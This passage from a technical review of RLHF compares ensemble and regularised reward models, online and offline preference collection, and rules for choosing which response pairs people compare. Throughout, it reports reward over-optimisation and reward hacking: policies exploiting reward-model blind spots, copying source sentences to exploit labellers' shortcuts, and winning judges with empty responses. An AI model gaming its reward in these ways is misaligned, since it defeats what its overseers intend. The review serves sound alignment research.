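| HHH-Alignment | 40,000 | 70.3% | 72.2% | 78.7% |
| MT-Bench | 400,000 | 71.2% | 73.7% | 73.4% |
| MT-Bench | 40,000 | 69.1% | 71.1% | 73.0% |
| RewardBench | 400,000 | 76.3% | 76.6% | 77.6% |
| RewardBench | 40,000 | 68.2% | 69.3% | 78.4% |

The advantage over the ensemble is clearest with 40,000 comparisons. With 400,000, the ensemble was slightly ahead on MT-Bench, and with the 2-billion-parameter model it was also ahead on RewardBench, by 71.0% to 70.8%. Preserving old features plausibly matters most when there is little new data to learn from. But freezing the features completely gave the worst results on all three test sets for the 2-billion-parameter model, so some change is necessary.

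The paper also used a gold model to test for over-optimisation. Selecting the best of up to 405 responses with a standard 7-billion-parameter reward model gave a gold score of about 0.5, while selecting with the regularised model, GRM, gave 1.5. The ensembles, especially those using the minimum of their members' scores, were more robust than the standard model but less robust than GRM. Under PPO, gold scores for the other methods began to fall early in training, while GRM's kept rising. With 25% of the labels flipped, GRM's gold score still peaked above 1.0 and did not decline significantly.

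These results favour regularisation over a small ensemble with shared pre-training, with about a third of the computation. They don't show how regularisation compares with an ensemble whose members have different pre-training, and the main experiments don't include an ensemble of regularised models. The gold model was fine-tuned from Mistral 7B, the language model the larger proxies started from, so staying close to the original features may have brought GRM closer to this gold model than it would to people's preferences. That can't explain the whole advantage, because GRM also did better when the proxy started from Gemma, a different language model.

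### Ensembles and single models since 2025

Ensembles remain the most common way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty, according to *RewardUQ*, but much recent work looks for substitutes that need less computation. Pan and colleagues consider ensembles too computationally demanding for reinforcement learning with large language models, and instead use a single reward model that predicts several quantiles of the reward. They take the median as the score and the width of the interval between quantiles as the uncertainty, which helps stabilise the policy's training. Noise in the ratings also widens the interval, so being cautious about uncertain rewards can discourage good responses that people judge inconsistently.

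Neither approach has eliminated over-optimisation. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that ensembles and weight averaging make reward models more robust to unfamiliar data but leave blind spots that a policy can exploit. *UMM-RM* similarly argues that improved single models can still inherit systematic biases.

*HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, on pairs of a good response and one altered to exploit a known weakness. On average, the models scored the good response higher in 68% to 84% of pairs, but every model did poorly on at least one type of alteration. The 20-billion-parameter model did worse than several smaller ones on most types, so larger models were not always more robust.

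One of the worst failures involved "hedge stripping", presumably the removal of phrases that express uncertainty. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, apparently a later model from Yang and colleagues' family, scored the good response higher in only 21% of these pairs, compared with 40% for FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-8B, a conventional reward model. If both models judged the same pairs, both failed on at least 39% of them. An ensemble of the two would also fail on those pairs, whether it used the mean or the minimum of their scores. The models' names suggest that both started from Llama 3 language models, so some of the overlap may come from shared pre-training.

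## Collecting comparisons during training or beforehand

New human judgements can correct an error that every member of an ensemble shares, but labels gathered before training can miss errors that appear only later, as happened with the 2017 Pong agents that rallied without scoring. The evidence from language models is harder to interpret, partly because researchers use "online" for three different things:

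- new responses, which the current policy writes and then learns from, in place of a stored set
- new labels on those responses, from people or from whatever stands in for them
- a reward model refitted to the new labels

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) defines a version of online learning in which each round starts with the current policy answering a prompt. The answers are labeled, the reward model is refitted to every label so far, and the next policy is derived from the new reward model and the original reference policy. Many systems called "online" only generate new responses with the current policy. A frozen reward model can score any number of these responses without more human labeling, but its scores add no new information about what people want.

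*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) and *Efficient Exploration at Scale* tested the value of new labels and a refitted reward model. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) instead compared new responses with stored ones and kept the judge fixed. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) and *CroCo* (2026) did much the same. The table shows which ingredients were present on each side of each comparison.

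| Study | New responses | New labels | Refitted reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Both sides | Online only | Online only |
| Bai and colleagues | Both sides | Online only | Online only |
| *Efficient Exploration at Scale* | Both sides | Online only | Online only |
| Tang and colleagues | Online only | Neither | Neither |
| Lanchantin and colleagues | Online only | Online only, for mathematics | Neither |
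| *CroCo* | Online only | Neither | Neither |

The "offline" system of 2019 is therefore similar to the "online" system of 2024. In both, the policy learns from its own responses and a frozen model evaluates them.

### The first experiments on language models

Ziegler and colleagues fine-tuned a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on four tasks. Two involved continuing a passage from a book, in either a positive or a vividly descriptive style, and the other two involved summarising news articles or Reddit posts. Labellers picked the best of four responses each time.

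In the offline runs, every labelled response came from the original model. In the online runs, labelling was scheduled so that three quarters of the labels after the initial batch arrived by the halfway point. Policy training paused if the labels fell behind schedule, and the system retrained the reward model 19 times.

The benefit depended on the task. With 5,000 labels, labellers preferred the online model's continuations in 50% of cases for positive style and 52% for descriptive style. With 60,000 labels, they preferred its summaries for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit, which doesn't match its own table of results.)

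Those summary results are noisy. On Reddit, the online model with 60,000 labels beat the one with 30,000 only 40% of the time. Extra labels are unlikely to have made the model worse, so differences between runs can probably shift a win rate by ten percentage points, compared with an online advantage of 14 or 15. The agreement between the two datasets makes luck a less likely explanation, but it is weak evidence.

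Ziegler and colleagues suggest that the style tasks need very little data, which fits their finding that 5,000 labels did as well as 20,000. A reward model that recognises a cheerful sentence from the original model can probably recognise one from the trained policy too, but the trained policy's summaries can go wrong in ways that the original model's never did.

The policy also learned the labellers' habits from the new labels. The online models copied whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news, and labellers preferred the results to summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues think some labellers checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. Labellers from the same service judged the final comparison, so the online model's win rate may partly reflect their use of this shortcut.

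Bai and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, collected comparisons in repeated rounds. Crowdworkers chatted with 52-billion-parameter models and chose the more helpful of two responses at each turn. The first 44,000 helpfulness comparisons used responses from a model trained without reinforcement learning. Another 52,000 used a system that usually drew 16 responses and kept the one with the highest reward. The last 22,000 used policies trained with RLHF, which the team replaced about once a week for about five weeks. In each round, the team trained a new reward model on both old and new data, and then a new policy. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's responses less varied, so the team deployed several versions at once.

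Crowdworkers clearly preferred the final online model to the earlier ones, but it also had about 20% more data and better training settings. The team therefore ran a controlled experiment with two policies that used the same settings and the same number of comparisons. One used the 44,000 early comparisons, and the other used an equal mixture of about 15,000 from each stage. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

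This is better evidence for repeated collection than the 2019 result, although it doesn't isolate the effect of the weekly rounds. A third of the mixture came from best-of-16 selection, which requires no policy training. The prompts used for reinforcement learning also differed, because the team took them from each set of comparisons. The crowdworkers changed over the project, too. Bai and colleagues expect that worker quality improved, which would have made the later labels better regardless of which model wrote the responses.

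### Why labels go out of date

A reward model is most accurate on responses like those that people have compared, and training moves the policy away from them. With a KL penalty of weight $\lambda$, the policy that maximises the training objective is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\hat r(x,y)/\lambda}.$$

Suppose that 1% of the original policy's responses end with a list of sources, that the reward model gives those responses one extra point, and that $\lambda = 0.25$. Training multiplies the odds of a source list by $e^4$, or about 55, so 36% of the best policy's responses will have one. If people compared 1,000 random pairs of responses from the original policy, only about 20 pairs would set a response with a source list against one without, and those 20 judgements would be the only direct evidence for the extra point. Among 1,000 pairs from the best policy,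 about 460 would make the same contrast, so the comparisons would soon show if the extra point was a mistake.

Tang and colleagues observed the loss of accuracy directly by checking a frozen preference model's choices against a gold model during a training run. Its accuracy declined as the policy's responses grew less like the labelled ones. Bai and colleagues found that accuracy on held-out comparisons was 74% for their first set, 70% for the best-of-16 set and 67% for the online set, even with a reward model trained on all three. The likely reason here is instead that good responses are harder to tell apart, which makes new labels harder to predict even though they keep the reward model relevant.

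Theory also supports updating the policy that supplies the data. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves that a learner that samples only from the original policy needs, in the worst case, a number of comparisons at least proportional to $C/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error and $C$ is larger when the original policy rarely produces the responses that matter. Halving the permitted error therefore quadruples this minimum. A learner that samples from its own updated policy can improve its coverage of those responses as it learns, and with large enough batches it avoids the need for most of these comparisons.

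### Five explanations for the gap

Tang and colleagues study the narrower question of why training on fresh responses should help when two policies start from the same set of human comparisons and nobody adds any labels.

Their offline policies used a method related to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. For a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$, let

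$$\Delta = \log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}.$$

DPO minimises $\log(1+e^{-\lambda\Delta})$. Tang and colleagues used a variant called IPO, which minimises $(\lambda\Delta - \tfrac12)^2$. At their usual setting of $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss reaches zero when $\Delta = 5$. The ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's is then about 148 times what it was at the start.

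The online policies used the same loss, but on pairs of their own responses. A frozen preference model labelled these pairs. An 11-billion-parameter gold model provided the original labels for four datasets: Reddit summaries, helpful dialogue, harmless dialogue and comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between chatbots. The policies and the frozen preference model normally had 770 million parameters each.

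At the same KL divergence from the starting policy, the online policies generally had a higher win rate according to the gold model, and their best results were higher on all four datasets. The margin was largest for summaries and helpful dialogue. Tuning can't explain the online policies' advantage, since the team tried many settings for the offline policies and only one for the online ones. Both kinds of policy eventually over-optimised.

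An online policy changes as it trains, so its data may cover a wider range of responses. Tang and colleagues saved every labelled pair from an online run and trained a new policy on them. In the original order, this reproduces the online run, because the same starting point and the same data give the same updates. When they shuffled the pairs, coverage stayed the same but most of the online advantage disappeared. A little shuffling did no harm. Apparently the responses have to come from roughly the current policy. On Chatbot Arena, however, shuffled data came much closer to online performance.

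To test whether the stored responses were too poor to learn from, the team generated pairs from a fully trained online policy, had the gold model label them and trained a new policy offline on the result. The new policy barely improved on its starting point and did far worse than the policy that had generated the data. Better responses with better labels did not help, because the new policy hardly ever wrote anything like them.

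Other mixtures support this. Offline training went better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting policy. Pairing responses from an early online policy with responses from a late one did not bring the same gain, even though they differed greatly in quality. None of the new datasets clearly beat the original, whose responses were already close to what the starting policy would write.

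A policy trained this way can also classify response pairs, since $\Delta$ is positive when the policy ranks the preferred response higher. The separate preference model was more accurate, scoring 70% to 90% on its training data, compared with a peak of about 70% for the offline policies. Among the offline policies, accuracy had little relation to win rate. The online policies were slightly worse than chance at classifying the stored pairs but still wrote better responses.

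The loss function allows both responses to become less likely. If the preferred response becomes $e^2$ times less likely and the rejected one $e^7$ times less likely, then $\Delta = 5$ and the loss is zero. Tang and colleagues found that stored preferred responses did become less likely in all their runs, most sharply in the offline ones. The lost probability moves to other responses, and offline training does not evaluate those responses. In online training, the policy soon samples them and the preference model judges them.

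I would not take this test as ruling out any role for the judge's accuracy.

 The experiments compared policies that classified well with policies that classified badly, and never made the frozen preference model itself more or less accurate.

IPO and DPO both raise the likelihood of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, which might cause the gap between online and offline training. With a simpler loss that only makes the preferred response more likely, online training still did better, except on Chatbot Arena, where offline training did as well or slightly better. But with this loss, training on shuffled online data worked about as well as online training, so here coverage does explain the gap.

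Policies with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters still did better when trained online. Their advantage over ordinary offline training shrank slowly as model size increased, but their advantage over training on shuffled online data shrank much faster on two of the three tasks.

Coverage therefore matters more than the first test suggests, at least for larger policies and simpler losses. This is little help to anyone who wants to avoid online training, because an online run must first produce the shuffled data.

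### What online collection costs

In these experiments, a model supplied the labels immediately. Ziegler and colleagues used human labellers and found fully online collection so troublesome that they planned to stop using it. Labelling, reward modelling and policy training ran at the same time, so a bug in one stopped the others, and the team often had to switch to offline runs to find it. To avoid delays, the system kept at least 1,000 queries in the labellers' queue.

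Collecting comparisons during training hurt quality control most. The labelling company mixed in test questions with known answers, based on the original model's responses. As the policy changed, these became easier to tell apart from the real queries. By the time the company identified a careless worker, some of that worker's answers might already have been used to train the reward model. In an earlier version of the project, labellers gave scores from 1 to 10, and the scores drifted as they got used to the changing responses. Comparisons avoid a drifting scale, but the group of labellers can still change, as can their standards for choosing between two responses.

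Ziegler and colleagues recommended working in batches instead, by labeling some responses, freezing the reward model, training the policy, and then labeling responses from the new policy. Bai and colleagues' weekly rounds follow this pattern. Batching leaves time to check the labels, but the reward model is always somewhat out of date.

Fixed data is simpler still, because a team can inspect it before training, reuse it and compare several methods on the same labels. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) acknowledges the results in favour of online training but argues that offline methods are still worth developing, especially ones that go beyond the original DPO. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) names two main challenges with preference data: the cost and complexity of collecting it, and the need to collect it on outputs from the model being trained. Meeting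 that need adds to the cost and complexity.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) takes an intermediate approach, mixing existing data with one batch of responses generated by the policy before training. This keeps the data close to the starting policy, which was the most useful property in Tang and colleagues' offline tests, but the responses still become less representative of the policy's output as training changes it.

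### Offline, semi-online and online training since 2024

*LIONs* (2024) gives an idea of how many comparisons fresh responses can save. A model trained with offline DPO on 10,000 pairs, then with one round of online training on another 10,000, did as well on a chat benchmark as one trained with offline DPO on 100,000 pairs. Scores on general knowledge benchmarks hardly changed.

Lanchantin and colleagues generated responses with a copy of the policy and varied $s$, the number of training steps between updates to that copy. Training is fully online when $s = 1$ and offline when the copy is never updated. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and also tested GRPO, an online algorithm that rewards each response by how far it exceeds the average for the same prompt.

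| Training | Math500 accuracy | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4% | 21.3% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 38.3% |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 100$ | 58.9% | – |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 10$ | 57.2% | 59.4% |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 5$ | – | 60.7% |
| Online DPO, $s = 1$ | 58.7% | 60.1% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 55.0% |

Math500 is a set of mathematics problems. AlpacaEval measures how often a language model, here GPT-4o, prefers the policy's answers to a fixed set of answers, with a correction for length. Offline training scored lowest among the trained models on both, but training on responses up to 100 steps old did as well on mathematics as training on fresh ones. Tang and colleagues' finding that slight shuffling is harmless is consistent with this. This study involved no human labelling, but if the result also holds for human labels, collecting them in batches may work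 nearly as well as collecting them continuously.

The gap is much larger for chat than for mathematics, but harder to trust. In mathematics, a program checked each answer against a known solution. For chat, a frozen reward model ranked the responses, and the final judge was another language model that may share some of the reward model's biases. The chat runs also used only 1,000 prompts for 1,500 steps, so the offline policy was presumably trained on the same responses many times, while the online policy kept getting new ones.

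*CroCo*, which trains models across languages, found the opposite. With the same reward model, offline DPO rose to about 0.6 above its baseline within 200 steps and stayed there, while online DPO remained within 0.2 of the baseline and varied much more. *CroCo* attributes this to a feedback loop in which the online policy is repeatedly exposed to the reward model's biases and learns to exploit them, whereas offline training uses the reward model only once, to label a fixed dataset. But Lanchantin and colleagues also used a separate, frozen reward model for chat, and online training did better there. A frozen reward model may be good enough for one task and too easy to exploit on another, and its quality matters more when it scores fresh responses.

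*Efficient Exploration at Scale* combines new responses with new labels and a continually updated reward model. A large reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback, supplied the labels in place of people. The offline version collected labels for responses from the starting policy, fitted its own reward model to them and then trained the policy. The online version updated its reward model and policy after every 64 labels. With an added rule for choosing which responses to compare, it needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the offline version trained on 200,000.

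That tenfold saving is the combined effect of several changes. One is a small constant added to the training signal for every response, without which online training improved at first and then collapsed. The reward model also mattered. When the team updated the policy directly from the labels, the results still beat offline training but fell well short of the full online method. The policy wrote 16 responses to each prompt and the simulated person compared only two, so the reward model could apply what it had learned to the other 14. The paper also predicts a thousandfold saving at a million labels, extrapolating from runs of at most 200,000.

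The simulated person answers immediately. With real labellers, a run that collects 20,000 labels in batches of 64 would have to pause more than 300 times to wait for answers, unless training continued with a slightly older reward model.

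## Choosing which responses to compare in language-model training

A policy that writes 16 responses to a prompt produces 120 possible pairs, far more than people can judge. In 2022, Gleave and Irving found no benefit from using ensemble disagreement to choose among pairs, but language models and selection rules have both changed since then. In one 2026 study, policies trained on random pairs did about as well as those trained on selected pairs. In another from the same year, policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 selected pairs did better than those trained on 60,000 random pairs. The two 2026 studies drew their responses from very different pools and used different models to predict how far apart two responses were in quality.

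### Entropy and margins against random pairs

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested a selection rule during online DPO. Each training step went as follows:

1. The policy wrote several responses to each prompt in a batch.
2. The rule ranked the prompts by entropy, estimated as the average of $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$ over the responses, and kept the highest-ranked ones.
3. For each pair of responses to those prompts, the rule computed the margin between their implicit rewards, $\lambda \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, and kept the pairs with the largest margins.
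4. A judge picked the better response in each remaining pair, and the policy trained on the answers.

The baseline skipped the second and third steps and took the same number of pairs at random.

Only the rule's ranking of prompts is based on uncertainty, although Oh and colleagues describe the whole rule that way. DPO treats the margin as the log-odds that one response beats the other, so a large margin means that the policy already implies a confident preference. At a margin of 3, the implied probability is 95%. If the judge agrees, the slope of the loss with respect to the margin is only 0.05 in size, compared with 0.5 for a pair with no margin, so the policy learns much less from the pair than it would if the judge disagreed. At the first step, the rule provides no basis for selection because the policy and the reference are identical and every margin is zero.

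The team fine-tuned four open models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, using 10,000 examples for each of three tasks: harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. The judges included DeBERTa (a small, weak reward model), Skywork (a strong one), Beaver (which specialises in safety) and three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5. The judge that supplied the labels also compared the trained policy's responses with the starting model's to give a win rate. The team used seven standard benchmarks to check whether the policy had kept its general ability.

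The experiments covered 27 combinations of task, policy and judge, with three runs each. Random pairs gave the higher average win rate in 17 combinations and selected pairs in the other ten. The table shows some of these differences.

| Task, policy and judge | Win rate, random | Win rate, selected | Change in ability, random | Change in ability, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Gemma-2B, Beaver | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.6 | +0.1 |
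| Harmlessness, Gemma-2B, DeBERTa | 78.9% | 97.4% | −12.4 | −0.4 |
| Harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B, GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Instructions, Llama-3.2-3B, DeBERTa | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.1 | −9.4 |
| Instructions, Gemma-2B, Skywork | 53.0% | 56.0% | −9.6 | −9.4 |

With the three GPT-5 judges on general instructions, policies trained on selected pairs won between 49% and 52% of comparisons with the model they started from, so training had almost no benefit. Policies trained on random pairs won between 53% and 58%.

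Oh and colleagues suggest that selection might still stabilize fragile training, because Gemma-2B kept its general ability on the harmlessness task with selected pairs and lost much of it with random ones. But each average covers only three runs. With Beaver as the judge, two runs that lost almost nothing and one that lost about 28 points would produce the published mean and standard deviation. Across all 27 combinations, average ability fell by more than nine points in six cases with random pairs and in three with selected pairs. If each case reflects one failed run, then six of 81 runs failed with random pairs and three of 81 with selected pairs, which is weak evidence of a difference.

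Win rates from the judge that supplied the labels can also be misleading. In one run with Gemma-2B and Beaver, the responses grew shorter until all 16 sampled responses were empty, yet the policy's win rate passed 70%.

Selection was also slow. A cycle of choosing pairs and updating the policy took 181 seconds, 20.2 times as long as the 9 seconds for random pairs. This delay is serious when a model supplies labels immediately. It would matter less with human labellers, since the extra 172 seconds is shorter than the five minutes that Gleave and Irving assumed for a single comparison of summaries. Even then, the extra time isn't justified for a rule that doesn't improve the policy.

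Oh and colleagues attribute the result to strong pre-training and to a pool made up of the policy's own responses, in which almost any pair is useful. The preference for large implicit margins may also be a cause. They tested only this one rule, so the result doesn't show that ensemble disagreement or a diversity rule would also fail.

### Thompson sampling and large predicted gaps

*ActiveUltraFeedback* draws its candidates from 30 open models with between 0.5 and 671 billion parameters. Every model answers every prompt, so the responses to each prompt range from excellent to very poor. The system works through the prompts in batches of 64. For each prompt, it predicts the reward of all 30 responses, selects one pair and gets a label from a large language model, Qwen3-235B. After each batch, it updates its reward predictions.

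The predictions come from an ensemble of small networks, or heads, on top of a frozen reward model with 4 billion parameters. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) had used such heads with double Thompson sampling to choose training data for a reward model. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) uses similar components, as do Melo and colleagues.

Heads that share frozen features could easily converge on the same predictions. *ActiveUltraFeedback* therefore penalises each head for moving away from its own random starting weights, and the penalty fades as training goes on. The mean of the heads' predictions, plus or minus a multiple of their standard deviation, gives each response an interval of plausible rewards. Suppose that four responses have these intervals:

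| Response | Mean predicted reward | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2.5 to 3.5 |
| B | 2.8 | 2.3 to 3.3 |
| C | 1.0 | −1.0 to 3.0 |
| D | −1.0 | −1.5 to −0.5 |

Four of the rules in the study use the intervals like this:

- **Double Thompson sampling (DTS)** draws a random reward for each response from within its interval and takes the response with the highest draw. It then repeats the draws until a different response comes first, and pairs the two. In the example, it picks A and B about 94% of the time.
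- **Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS)** chooses its first response in the same way. For the second, it makes fresh draws and takes the response with the lowest one. It pairs D with A or B about 95% of the time.
- **DeltaUCB** makes no random draws. It looks for the largest gap that the intervals allow, measured from the top of one interval to the bottom of another. Here that is A and D, with a gap of 3.5 − (−1.5) = 5.
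- **InfoMax** takes the pair whose predicted preference is most uncertain. It picks B and C, because the probability that B wins could be anywhere from 0.33 to 0.99.

Double Thompson sampling (DTS) comes from research on duelling bandits, problems in which a learner looks for the best option by comparing two at a time. It soon stops comparing poor options, which is sensible when the learner is judged on the quality of every option it chooses along the way. When the aim is to collect training data, however, it produces many comparisons between two strong responses that hardly differ.

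The team compared these rules with random pairs and several fixed procedures. MaxMin has the judge score all 30 responses and pairs the best with the worst. DeltaQwen always pairs a response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. It assumes the larger model's response is better, so it needs no labels. For each rule, the team used the resulting pairs to train a policy with DPO and, separately, an ordinary reward model. The policy's score is its average on tests of mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and chat, and the reward model's score comes from RewardBench 2. The table shows gains over the starting model in percentage points and the average gap between winning and losing responses on the judge's five-point scale.

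| Rule | Average gap in quality | Gain, policy | Gain, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.96 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| InfoMax | 0.51 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| DTS | 0.27 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| MaxMin | 3.32 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| DeltaQwen | 1.63 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| DRTS | 2.78 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 2.59 | 12.0 | 33.9 |

Every rule that produced larger gaps than random selection also produced a much better policy. Much of the gain came from chat, but with chat excluded, DRTS still scored 8.3 points, compared with 3.6 for random pairs. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB outperformed those trained on 60,000 random pairs, which is the basis for the claimed sixfold saving in labels. Reward models improved more gradually with additional data.

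The scores in the table probably make the two new rules look somewhat better than they are. When the team repeated the selection with five random seeds, the policy gained an average of 11.4 points with DRTS and 10.1 with DeltaUCB, still more than twice the gain from random pairs. But the reward model's gains fell to 27.7 and 28.2, about the same as the 27.8 from random pairs. The team had tuned some of the ensemble's settings for each active rule, and separately for policies and reward models, while random selection had no such settings. The evidence for choosing pairs with large gaps is therefore strong for training a policy with DPO but weak for training a reward model.

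Which selection rule works best also depends on the training algorithm. With IPO and with SimPO, a related method that adjusts for response length, random pairs did much better than they had with DPO, as long as there were enough of them. DRTS and DeltaUCB were still among the best rules and reached their top scores with fewer labels. DeltaQwen, the best rule for DPO, fell well behind.

How much the ensemble's uncertainty contributes is unclear. MaxMin and DeltaQwen trained strong policies without using it. The obvious control would pair the responses with the highest and lowest mean predictions, but none of the study's nine rules does this. The frozen model under the heads was already a capable reward model, so mean predictions alone might have been enough to find large gaps.

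The range of quality in the pool seems to matter. DRTS did substantially worse with a pool of only the 15 largest models, but it remained competitive with just ten models, the five largest and the five smallest. Selection by gap needs some bad responses to choose from, and a pool sampled from the policy itself may not contain many.

### The case for near-ties

An older intuition is that people should instead judge the pairs whose outcome is hardest to predict, because a label adds little when the outcome is obvious. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) turn a version of this idea into a method with a guarantee.

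They assume a fixed set of pairs and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. Write $z$ for the difference between the features of the two responses in a pair and $\theta$ for the true weights, so that $z^\top\theta$ is the gap in reward. The learner has to find out which response is better in every pair, and must get them all right with probability at least $1-\delta$. Their simpler rule gives each pair the score

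$$D(z) - |z^\top\hat\theta|,$$

where $\hat\theta$ is the current estimate of the weights and $D(z)$ is the half-width of the confidence interval around the estimated gap. The rule queries the pair with the highest score.

| Pair | Estimated gap | Half-width | Interval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 to 5.0 | −1.0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.3 to 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.3 | −0.1 |

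Pair 1 has the widest interval, so a rule that reduces the largest uncertainty would query it, even though the whole interval is above zero and the better response is already known. Pair 2 still needs labels because its interval includes zero. Pair 3 is just as close to a tie, but its better response is already known. The rule illustrated here therefore selects pairs whose better response is still unknown, and a small gap is only one possible reason for not knowing which is better.

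The saving can be large in an idealised case with $d$ pairs, each depending on a different weight, where one pair has a small gap $\epsilon$ and the rest have a gap of 1. Spreading labels almost evenly takes on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ labels, because every pair gets as many as the hardest one needs. Zhao and Jun's rule takes on the order of $d + 1/\epsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and $\epsilon = 0.1$, these expressions equal 10,000 and 200, before constants and logarithmic factors.

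The guarantee for general problems belongs to a more elaborate algorithm, which plans its queries in rounds. The main term in the number of labels it needs is proportional to

$$\rho^* = \min_{\lambda}\max_z \frac{z^\top H_\lambda^{-1} z}{(z^\top\theta)^2}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of labels each pair receives, and $H_\lambda$ is the Fisher information from those labels. The numerator is the uncertainty about a pair's gap and the denominator is the square of the gap, so halving all the gaps roughly quadruples the labels needed. Zhao and Jun also prove a lower bound for any method that meets the same standard. If no pair is more one-sided than 98 to 2, $\rho^*$ is at most about seven times the corresponding quantity in the lower bound.

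After the algorithm has chosen all its queries, it collects a fresh set of labels for the same pairs and fits the final weights to those alone. It can't use the first set for the final fit because the confidence formula is valid only if earlier answers didn't influence the choice of pairs. Collecting the second set would be expensive with human labellers.

Zhao and Jun tested the simpler rule on the human comparisons that Bai and colleagues had collected, using features from a frozen language model with 2 billion parameters. Each method chose 50 pairs at a time. Over 50 runs, their rule gave consistently more accurate predictions on held-out pairs than random selection and four other active methods. D-optimal design, a standard method that spreads queries over the feature space, did well at first and then levelled off. Picking the pairs with the smallest estimated gaps started slowly but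 eventually caught up.

Picking the smallest gaps can also fail badly. On artificial data with 60 easy pairs and 40 hard ones, Zhao and Jun's more elaborate algorithm gave confident results for more pairs than any other method after about 10,000 and 20,000 labels. The smallest-gap rule did far worse than every other method, including random selection. The hard pairs were all similar to each other, so the rule kept selecting queries about the same few features, and the labels provided little information about the rest. Bıyık and Sadigh encountered the same redundancy problem with batches of robot queries.

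A simulation also supports comparing near-ties, but under conditions far from language-model training. In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) gave 100 items hidden values and had a program choose winners at random, with better odds for the better item. Their best method, Swiss InfoGain, adapts the chess-tournament practice of matching players with similar scores. It pairs items for which $p(1-p)$ is highest, where $p$ is the predicted probability of a win. This gives the same ranking of pairs as the entropy of the mean prediction. Swiss InfoGain needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while fitting a Bradley-Terry model to random pairs took more than 17,500 to outperform it.

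Choosing near-ties suits ranking a fixed list better than training a reward model. Once a list is roughly in order, the only remaining mistakes are between neighbours, so those are the pairs to compare. A reward model has to score responses that nobody has compared, and it can learn about a feature from any pair in which that feature differs. The simulated methods also calculate scores in different ways, so the choice of pairs doesn't account for the whole saving.

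### Preference variance

The methods so far mostly choose among pairs of responses. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, choose among prompts. A question such as "Are you an AI assistant?" produces nearly identical answers, and labelling them is probably a waste of time. A request for help with hacking a computer may produce anything from a refusal to full instructions.

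They measure this with preference variance, which is the variance of the predicted preference over pairs of responses to the same prompt. The starting policy writes $n$ responses, five in their experiments, and a separate reward model scores them. The estimate is then

$$\text{PVar}(x) = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\Big(\hat P[y_i \succ y_j] - \tfrac12\Big)^2.$$

Preference variance ranges from 0, when all the responses have the same score, to almost 0.25. Despite its name, it measures differences between responses under one reward model, not disagreement within an ensemble. A high value means that the typical pair has a clear winner, so preference variance belongs with the rules that favour large score gaps.

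Preference variance depends on the score gaps between all pairs of responses, not just the largest gap. If four responses score 0 and one scores 4, preference variance is 0.093. If the five score 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, it is 0.129. The largest gap is 4 in both cases, but in the second case every pair has a score difference to learn from.

Guo and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the rule. They bound the size of the DPO gradient for a prompt by a constant times the cube root of its preference variance, so a prompt with little variance can produce only small updates. This version of the bound uses the policy's own implicit rewards, which are all zero when training starts, so taken literally it implies that the policy could never begin to learn. A second version uses the separate reward model and adds an error term, which includes twice the largest disagreement between that model and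 the policy's implicit reward. Preference variance can't exceed 0.25, so any disagreement above 0.125 makes the error term larger than the preference variance itself. Given these problems with both versions, support for the rule has to come from experiments.

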